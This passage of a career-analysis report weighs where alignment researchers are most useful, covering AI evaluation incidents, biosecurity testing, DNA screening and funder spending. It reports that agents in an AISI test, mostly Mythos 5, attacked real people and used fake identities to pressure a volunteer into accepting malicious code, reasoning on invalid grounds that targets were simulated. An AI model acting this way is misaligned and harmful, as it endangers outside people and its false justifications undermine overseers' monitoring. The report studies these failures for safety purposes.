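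Finding the affected runs was harder. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, and noticed the batch only when gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Data engineers could do most of this kind of search, but someone who knows how models behave has to decide what the reviewing model should look for.

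### AISI's own failure

AISI's July incident is the most useful for judging who was needed, because AISI erred despite employing over 100 technical staff. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

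AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its test environment. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had thought this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. Nobody was watching the runs live. The AISI security team's general monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and the team then stopped every run within an hour.

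Network controls would have prevented most of this whatever the models intended, and AISI was already using them in all its other evaluations. So this was a containment failure, even though nothing broke out. But AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Alignment researchers were well placed to question that assumption, and AISI already had plenty of them. Hiring more would probably have done less good than giving a security engineer the authority to refuse the internet connection.

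AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Several of its teams did the work, with support from the NCSC. The first two changes are mostly security engineering. The third is work for evaluators, who have to make sure, for instance, that an agent can solve a task in the way they intended.

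AISI's alignment researchers then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe recreating the test in simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would hurt anyone. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

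Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers.

Even if a model does nothing wrong by attacking people it believes are simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because the model had such poor grounds for its belief. They also warn that false justifications could make models harder to monitor. Security engineers would probably not have discovered this, but they need to know it if their monitoring relies on reading a model's reasoning.

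A stricter network, rather than this finding, would have stopped the July incident. But companies that use agents for real work often have to give them internet access, so they can't rely on isolation as testers can. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, and that people also need to know why models exceed their limits, because models are increasingly left to work on long tasks unsupervised.

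### The engineers Anthropic moved

On 31 August 2026, after its own incidents, Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That number is equal to a quarter of the estimated technical AI safety workforce worldwide a year earlier. Anthropic filled these jobs with product engineers even though it employs some of the world's best-known alignment researchers.

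It may simply have had more product engineers to spare. But the choice also makes sense as comparative advantage, since a good product engineer can learn to tighten access controls without giving up any alignment research. An alignment researcher who applies for a general security job competes with these engineers and with security specialists who already know the work. On a team that monitors AI agents, the researcher would have a much better chance of adding something the others can't.

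## Biosecurity and biodefence

People in the field use "biosecurity" to mean both biodefence and efforts to keep dangerous pathogens, and the knowledge of how to make them, from people who would misuse them. Much of the work happens in laboratories, factories and sewage works, so it looks like the hardest of the four fields for an alignment researcher to enter, though the difficulty depends on the job. Alignment skills transfer well to measuring whether AI helps people do dangerous biology and to limiting what AI models learn or reveal. They transfer less well to screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new pathogens, where general ML skill matters more. They are almost no use for making respirators, cleaning air or developing vaccines.

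### Testing what models know

The best-known measure of a model's biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio. Its questions are about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements has a 1 in 16 chance of getting it right.

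Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and their colleagues. A high score shows only that a model can give good advice about an experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The developer counts 279 questions in the full test, while the Hindustan Times gives the total as 322. The developer's result is based on 107 questions because it left out the 172 that require images.

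Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which an ML researcher could not have done. Running the test is much easier. AISI has released a program called Inspect that puts questions to a model and scores the answers, and an alignment researcher could probably set it up in a day, as could most programmers.

### Testing what people can do with a model

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much language models help people who know little biology. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, either with models or without. Across eight sets of tasks, all done at a computer, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95%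 confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, about half what the latest models score alone, though some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used. Alignment researchers who have practised elicitation would have something to teach here.

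Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the same kind of comparison in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, using one that does not cause disease. Their only teaching was safety training and a short introduction to language models. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

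The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of those with language models did (5.2%), and five of those without (6.6%). Both figures were far lower than anyone had expected:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by biology experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
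| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of success. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that staff recorded.

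Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The models studied are now more than a year old. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on skills people can learn only by practising. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The original records suggested that 56 people with language models had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so poor technique seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had tried a plan that could have worked. Twelve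 out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original records implied. The models had often recommended the wrong materials, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, has planned another study of novices for 2026.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on amateurs' lack of laboratory skill to keep people safe.

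The reanalysis is a fairly good example of how the skills of alignment researchers and biologists differ. Alignment researchers are used to reading long transcripts, but the advice in these transcripts looked plausible, and it took a biologist to see that it was mistaken.

### Who ran the trial

Ten of the trial's 12 authors worked at Active Site. Five people designed it: Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman, Alyssa Mathiowetz, Luca Righetti and Joe Torres. Kleinman had worked on vaccines, according to MATS's *Active Site*, and Torres has a doctorate in molecular and cell biology. Righetti, by contrast, is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI who also helps METR make evaluations more rigorous, according to MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe*. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped design and run the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was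 one of three funders, and Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

Mostly biologists ran the largest test of whether AI helps people in a laboratory, with advice from people who evaluate AI. Active Site has since advertised for another biologist, a research associate with a background in cell or molecular biology.

The chemical and biological team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is more mixed. In a May 2026 job advertisement, AISI listed ML researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, policy specialists and "talented generalists" among the team's members. The job was for a senior engineer to build the systems the team uses to run its experiments. Applicants needed to write reliable software and be familiar with ML tools, while familiarity with computational biology was only a bonus. An alignment researcher who is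 a strong engineer could apply without retraining, but would be competing with software engineers who have never worked on alignment.

### Limiting what models learn and reveal

Developers can try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by removing some of the training data, or they can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also run a classifier, a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help someone with little scientific training make a weapon.

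Despite these precautions, 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses. The figure comes from novices' own reports about 2025 models, and much of the information also has peaceful uses. Still, it suggests that much work remains.

Alignment researchers already train models and attack safeguards, so they are well qualified for this work. Righetti's proposed projects for young researchers include finding a way to compare different companies' classifiers, which is more a problem of test design than of biology. A virologist still has to decide which requests are dangerous, because a classifier that blocks too much will hinder vaccine development.

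This work is also worthwhile for someone who expects default training to be enough to align AI systems, because a perfectly obedient system can still help a terrorist who uses it. Solving alignment would make it easier for developers to get a model to refuse, but they would still have to decide what it should refuse and test whether the refusals hold up under attack.

Specialised biological models are harder for alignment researchers to handle. Developers train them on genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text, and a fairly small one can be very capable, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold could easily miss such a model. There may also be no conversation in which the model could refuse a request. Researchers can study its activations with much the same tools they use on language models, and the company Fourth Eon Biosecurity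 wants people to do this. But alignment researchers would need a biologist to interpret the results.

Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million from the government. One of its two purposes is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so it may well hire for this kind of work.

### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences before filling it. AI tools for designing proteins make this screening harder because they can propose a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different genetic sequence.

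In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design. The Tech (2025) reports that he, his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker used AI to generate altered versions of a toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed the companies' screening. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

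Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* two years later, in 2025, after a repair was in place. They had tested screening software on variants of hazardous proteins, more than 75,000 of them according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The software did not catch the variants consistently, so the researchers worked with the companies to improve it. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. All the variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as real proteins.

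The 12 authors had varied skills. Horvitz is an AI researcher with a medical degree, and Wittmann is an applied scientist who works on AI and proteins. Tessa Alexanian had worked on laboratory automation, DNA screening and compliance with the bioweapons convention, according to *Tessa Alexanian*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists. Other expertise came from the companies that make or screen DNA. The researchers told the people who could fix the flaw before they told the public, much as computer security researchers do when they find a hole in widely used software. Generating the variants required ML applied to proteins, which an alignment researcher would have had to learn first.

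Alignment researchers may be better suited to the next problem, which is predicting which dangerous proteins people might design in future. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said this would be a significant challenge. It means screening for what a protein does instead of what it resembles, and Fourth Eon is trying to do this partly by studying the internals of biological models. Many of the other jobs are ordinary software work. Aclid, which sells screening software, has advertised for an engineer to build compliance dashboards, biosecurity forms and systems for analysing genomes. By November 2026, the United States had introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline from *Science* in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Drafting and enforcing such rules is mainly work for lawyers and officials.

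### Detecting new pathogens

Doctors usually discover a new disease because people fall ill in unusual ways. A virus like HIV, which people can carry and pass on for years before they have symptoms, could infect a large part of the population before doctors notice it. SecureBio Detection, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, is trying to find such a virus earlier. It collects wastewater, to which everyone contributes, and nasal swabs, which give better samples from fewer people. It then sequences the genetic material in them without deciding in advance what to look for. Software searches the results for sequences that look engineered or are becoming more common.

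Much of the difficulty is statistical. If the software checks 100,000 genetic patterns a week and wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff have ten false alarms to investigate each week. Making the software ten times stricter reduces that to one, but a real virus then has to spread further before anyone notices it. Researchers also have few examples to learn from. In MATS's *Evan Fields*, a SecureBio scientist warns applicants for one project that he has no cleanly labelled set of the genetic fragments the system should flag.

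An ML researcher could be very useful here, and so could a statistician or an engineer who has handled large amounts of data. Experience of alignment adds little, because a virus in a sewer can't recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as an AI model might.

### The case for engineers

Bradshaw (2021), in *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, argued that the field had plenty of people from biology, medicine and public policy but badly needed people who could design physical things, such as better protective equipment and buildings where disease spreads less easily. He specified that he did not mean software engineers.

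The biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving has since built a strategy around the same idea. *The four pillars* explains that an attacker can choose from many pathogens and alter them in many ways, as the Soviet Union's weapons programme did, so nobody can prepare a vaccine against every possibility. But good respirators and clean indoor air protect people from airborne particles whatever virus they carry. These defences could keep essential workers alive and working while scientists identify the pathogen and develop treatments. The plan therefore combines protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures.

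Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, and his colleagues think the plan could reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. That is a funder's judgement of its own strategy, and nobody can test it without a catastrophe. Respirators help only if enough people have them and wear them properly. But the argument for general defences does not depend on the exact figure, and it gets stronger if AI makes new pathogens easier to design, because a respirator can protect against a pathogen that screening software fails to recognise.

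Carrying out the plan requires people who can test materials, negotiate with manufacturers and manage stockpiles. Medical countermeasures need immunologists and people who can run clinical trials. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a member of the Coefficient Giving team writes that the field is especially short of people who can "truly own crucial projects". Most of the listed projects concern physical defences, policy or recruitment. Only two plainly suit alignment researchers: attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses, and building demonstrations that show policymakers what AI can do in biology.

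People can enter biodefence without a relevant degree. MATS, a ten-week fellowship best known for training alignment researchers, opened a biosecurity track in 2026 that includes a group working on physical defences. For this group, a background in physical science or engineering is helpful but not required. The mentors mainly want someone who will call companies, build prototypes and keep trying different approaches. Some alignment researchers are like that, but their ML knowledge would not be the reason to choose them.

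### People who changed fields

Jeff Kaufman was a programmer for 14 years before moving into biosecurity. He spent most of that time at Google, where he worked on making advertisements load faster and managed other engineers. In 2017 he considered working on pandemics but concluded that a software engineer could not do much. An adviser at 80,000 Hours told him in 2022 that this had changed. He joined what became SecureBio Detection that June and now leads it.

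Kaufman (2023), in *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, says that he had no formal biology lessons after ninth grade and learned nearly everything about the subject on the job. His skills in programming, data analysis, experimental design and managing people carried over. He chose the project partly because its staff had plenty of academic training but, in his view, "not enough experience building things". He thinks his approach works only where enough colleagues have proper biological training. A recent computer science graduate who had specialised in ML asked him about making a similar move. He replied that his long experience had made up for his lack of biology and that the field had few senior people to train beginners.

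Kaufman also gave up a good deal to move. In the interview *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), he recalls that he and his wife had donated half their income, more than $2 million between 2009 and 2022. He advises people who donate a lot to ask an organisation whether it would rather have their time or their money. After a year in the job, he noted that his team did not yet have a system that could detect anything, so most of the value of his move was still to come.

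Righetti, who works on AI governance and evaluation, came from closer to alignment, but he has applied that field to biology rather than left it. Torres, by contrast, was developing antiviral drugs before he turned to AI and helped lead the novice trial. *Joe Torres* lists about three years of work in virology and seven in immunology.

None of the three was an alignment researcher, and no alignment researcher's move into biosecurity appears to be documented nearly as well as Kaufman's. His case is encouraging for experienced engineers, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has spent four years training probes and has never managed a team. The first fellows on the MATS biosecurity track were due to finish in December 2026, and their later careers may provide better evidence.

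### Who has more to learn

No one has measured how long it takes an ML researcher to learn enough biology, or a biologist to learn to run evaluations. The time depends on the job. Kaufman was doing useful work on detection within a year, because most of it was programming and he could ask colleagues about the rest. Laboratory skills take much longer to learn. In the novice trial, only nine of 153 people completed the simplified core tasks after eight weeks of half-days. Writing good questions for the virology test probably takes a doctorate and several years of laboratory work.

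It seems quicker for a biologist to learn to measure whether AI helps people do dangerous biology than for an alignment researcher to learn the necessary biology. With Inspect and an AI coding assistant, someone who has never trained a model could probably run an existing test within weeks and write new questions for it within a few months. Learning to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, or has detected that it is being tested, might take a year or two of working with experienced evaluators.

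An alignment researcher could join a biosecurity project without first becoming a biologist. One good ML researcher can support several biologists, and some biosecurity experts are looking for that kind of help. In MATS's *Byron Cohen*, a mentor says his comparative advantage is strategy rather than hands-on ML, and that fellows must do the technical work independently.

AI assistants may shorten both routes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The help is probably more reliable for the biologist, who can run code and see at once whether it works. An ML researcher who gets bad advice about an experiment may not find out for weeks, as happened to many of the novices in Boston.

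## How funders have judged these moves

Funders choose every year between paying for alignment research and paying for the work that alignment researchers might move into. Their spending is some evidence of how much they value each, and better evidence than their job advertisements, which they write to attract applicants. But a rich funder can support both kinds of work at once, so its spending may not show which one a researcher with a single career should choose.

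Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest based partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

### An appeal for technical grantmakers

In *More on Deferral* (May 2026), Alex Lawsen asked people with backgrounds in ML, hardware or information security to join Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. He works there and was previously a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. He was writing for people who had never considered grantmaking or doubted their technical skills would be much use in it.

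Lawsen says the team lacks staff more than money, and technical staff most of all. Much of the work he considers most important never arrives as a proposal, so someone has to notice that it is missing, define a project and find a person to run it. This takes more time and a deeper understanding of the field than judging applications does.

Generalists can ask experts, as Lawsen's team often does, but sometimes there is no obvious expert, or nobody has worked out what to ask. With tens of millions of dollars at stake, Lawsen has also received contradictory answers from two of the world's top five or so experts on a subject. He then had to follow each expert's explanation of how things worked, raise objections and judge the replies, which is much easier for someone fluent in the subject. Even when experts agree, the grantmaker has to notice if one has answered a slightly different question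 from the one that needed answering.

He also wants grantmakers to know things that specialists have no reason to track, such as which groups are working on neighbouring problems, how five similar proposals compare and what work nobody is doing. Knowing a field this well lets a grantmaker learn more from half an hour with an expert. Without that knowledge, they may end up tracking only the field's "legible social surface", which presumably means things like who is well known and who works with whom.

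Lawsen's argument for technical staff is stronger than the career advisers' claim of a general shortage, because he explains why a few hours of expert advice may not be enough. But most of what he describes is interactional expertise, like that of Collins, who pressed Barish about power recycling but could not do the physics. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for a wider hiring round that month, says its roles "do not require that you have technical expertise" and that candidates need not be able to replicate a technical paper. Lawsen also wanted hardware and security people as much as ML people, and did not ask for alignment researchers in particular.

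He warns that people who love going as deep as possible into one technical subject probably wouldn't enjoy the job, and neither would people who see a gap and want to fill it themselves. Both descriptions fit a lot of good researchers. The job would suit researchers who like learning a subject quickly from other people and then moving on to another.

People who do suit grantmaking can have a large effect. Coefficient Giving says each of its grantmakers on AI and biosecurity is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many handle over $50 million in their first year. These sums overstate the value a grantmaker adds, because a colleague might have spent the money nearly as well. If a technical grantmaker made $10 million of annual grants 5% more valuable than a generalist would have, the gain would be worth $500,000 a year. It could be much larger if the post would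 otherwise stay empty and the grants would never be made, as Lawsen fears.

### The people it hires

Coefficient Giving looks for research experience mainly in jobs that involve judging research. In autumn 2025 its technical AI safety team had only three grantmakers and advertised for more in *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. The team wanted people who could assess whether a technical proposal was feasible and new. Published safety research was useful but not essential. For the most junior post, six months to two years of relevant experience was enough, and this could include time spent reading and talking about technical AI safety.

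In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney, who has a very different background, in charge of its work on US AI policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney has a master's degree in economics and had worked at several think tanks before co-founding another, the Institute for Progress, where he managed work on AI, immigration and how governments fund science. Coefficient Giving praised his knowledge of policy and his ability to spot talented people and promising projects. He took over from Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped to recruit him.

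Watney then advertised for a team. According to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a strong candidate would have depth in at least one of three areas: technical fluency, coalition-building, and finding people to start new policy organisations. An applicant could therefore get a job without knowing much about ML. Technical fluency here means following AI closely enough to form independent judgements and explain them to policymakers, which a good generalist could learn to do.

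Salaries follow the same pattern. The technical safety team offers higher pay to people with strong AI research backgrounds. Watney's team pays every grantmaker at a given level the same amount, starting at $189,000 a year, whichever of the three strengths they bring. This is a small piece of evidence that Coefficient Giving is more willing to pay extra for a research background in people who judge research than in people who work on policy.

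Its biosecurity team says that many of its most effective grantmakers do not have a background in biology. That is encouraging for both generalists and alignment researchers, who are equally new to the subject. The team also says that technical knowledge can be a significant asset where AI and biology overlap, and it was recruiting for that area in May.

### What it pays for

Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on almost everything connected with these moves. The categories below overlap, because it has published figures for individual teams as well as broader totals:

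| What the money was for | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $40 million | Over $130 million (forecast) | Not published |
| Grants by the AI governance and policy team | Not published | Over $140 million | Not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (forecast) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

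In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion to AI and biosecurity combined. By September, it expected to commit more than that to AI alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is unclear whether this total includes AI governance. Coefficient Giving's total for all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals, was just over $1 billion, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

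Coefficient Giving still funds alignment research on a large scale, so it has not endorsed leaving the field. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, the alignment research non-profit that Geoffrey Irving left the British government to start. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, one of the groups where Garriga-Alonso used to work. It approved $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

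The grant to Resolution helps alignment researchers leave government and continue alignment work elsewhere. Two of Irving's co-founders came from AISI's alignment team. The founders say in Resolution's launch announcement that they think alignment is not on track, and that developers' experiments are unlikely to give good reason for confidence before someone trains a superintelligent system. They want mathematical theory that would help predict when alignment methods will fail. They could have joined a developer, but they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found alignment was very hard.

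These sums overstate the demand for researchers because much of the money buys computing. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. A policy group needs little computing, so it can employ the same number of people for much less money. Comparing the totals for technical and policy work is therefore a poor way to judge which needs another person more.

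Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and 80 would be about 13% of the technical AI safety workforce estimated in September 2025. Its founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to start new organisations, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse. They don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision. So an experienced theorist who left for policy now would give up well-funded work that few others can do, while a beginner would give up much less.

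Coefficient Giving also pays individuals to change careers. *AI governance talent profiles I'd like to see apply for OP funding* (Hazell, 2023) describes a programme that covers graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time to explore a new field. Coefficient Giving was still offering money for career transitions in 2026. An alignment researcher could apply for it to move into governance, but a mathematician could use similar support to move into alignment. The funder's newest scheme, Project Tailwind, seeks founders for ambitious AI safety projects. In September Coefficient Giving wrote that many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, which encouraged them to leave their employers but not to give up alignment work.

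### The British government

Britain employs alignment researchers at AISI and also pays for alignment research elsewhere. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied. AISI invited full applications for 101 projects and chose 60, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded.

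Many of the grants brought people into alignment from other fields. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect what people do, and will apply this work to controlling AI. If economists can contribute, some of the researchers who leave alignment may be easier to replace than they think, at least in theoretical work. But it is too early to know how useful these projects will be.

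Ministers gave partly economic reasons for the fund. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that lack of trust is one of the biggest obstacles to AI adoption and that alignment research tackles it directly. A government that wants AI to be adopted has reason to fund alignment research even if its advisers think catastrophe is unlikely.

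In February AISI and ministers both promised a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason, but the departure of Irving and some of the alignment team, which had run the project, may have contributed to the change.

### Other funders

OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's case for research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". OpenAI relies on those methods and is arguing for insurance against their failure. Someone who thinks default training has a 99% chance of being enough can accept that argument, but it mainly supports approaches that differ from what developers already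 do. It gives researchers who improve existing training methods less reason to stay in alignment.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, puts more emphasis on restricting AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits on development, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Lawyers and advocates would do much of the work of getting such rules passed, though he also wants safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware. The fund also supports technical safety research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names it as one of the main backers of FAR.AI, another of Garriga-Alonso's former employers, along with Coefficient Giving and the science foundation Schmidt Sciences.

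Michael Dickens, an individual donor who explains his choices at length in public, prefers advocacy. His top candidates in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* included PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and MIRI. On the funding site Manifund, he wrote that public advocacy was probably the best use of the next donation for preventing extinction. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he argues that modest rules can lead to stronger ones. For instance, protecting whistleblowers might expose dangerous behaviour and raise concern, and monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut AI systems down later. He would prefer global regulation but admits he doesn't know how to bring it about. Like MIRI's case for policy, his argument has little force for someone who expects default training to be enough.

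### Is a policy fellowship worth the money?

Funders have also paid directly for technical people to enter policy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records a grant of $2,869,940 for 15 fellows and some of their host organisations, or about $191,000 per fellow. At that price, the full grant to Resolution would have paid for more than 800 fellowships.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, later assessed the Horizon Institute, which by then ran a similar fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service* calls Horizon one of the best ways to support new talent in technology policy. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people who work in American policy. Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, every fellow had found a host, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or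 public service. Horizon has more recently put the share who stay at over 90%.

Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on fellows' careers with confidence. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but people who have just had a well-paid fellowship are likely to say that. Comparing their later careers with those of applicants Horizon turned down would give stronger evidence.

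Dickens was much less impressed. He had listed Horizon among the organisations he would not fund, and a comment on *Samin's Shortform* reports that he gave a 55% probability that it did more harm than good. That is close to even, so he was expressing doubt more than condemnation. In August 2025 he asked Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, what he thought of the earlier criticism of Horizon. He was commenting on a post by Hazell (2025). *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* argues that short fellowships can change careers cheaply and that former fellows go on to train others.

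Trevor Levin, who also makes grants at Coefficient Giving and had recommended donating to Horizon, replied in a personal capacity. He thought fellows' public work was a poor measure of almost any talent programme, and preferred to judge programmes by where people end up shortly afterwards and how good those people are. He had spent some time assessing Horizon's fellows and thought they were good on average, but he could share little of the evidence and acknowledged that this was not a very satisfying answer.

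Dickens accepted that the fellows were talented and that Horizon placed them well. He worried that they might not use their positions to reduce the risk of human extinction, and thought their public work was better evidence of whether they would. The critics in Politico had feared almost the opposite, that the fellows would promote their funder's worries about extinction in Congress. Horizon says it does not select people for their beliefs. If that is true, it is a good reply to those critics, but it does not address Dickens's worry.

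Levin is right that public work is a bad measure, since congressional staff rarely publish under their own names and seldom get credit for a bill. But his own measure leaves out what people do in their jobs, which is what Dickens wanted to know. A donor who wants a particular danger reduced needs that information. It matters less to a donor who, like Founders Pledge, thinks government will make better decisions simply by understanding technology, and who can therefore be fairly happy with good people in good jobs.

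Research fellowships have the same problem. In the same discussion, Dickens cited figures for former fellows of the MATS training programme. About 80% were working on AI safety, but 10% were working to make AI more capable, which many MATS funders would consider harmful. A placement rate that counted both groups as successes would be misleading.

### What a better evaluation would compare

Placement and retention rates describe what happened to the fellows, but to know what a programme achieved, a funder also needs to know what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a programme spends $4 million on 20 fellows, and 18 of them work in policy three years later. The programme spent about $222,000 for each of those 18, and its retention rate is 90% whatever would have happened without it. If 12 of 20 similar applicants who narrowly missed a place also work in policy by then, the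 programme has added only six careers, at about $667,000 each. If equally good candidates would have filled half of those six posts anyway, it has added three, at about $1.3 million each.

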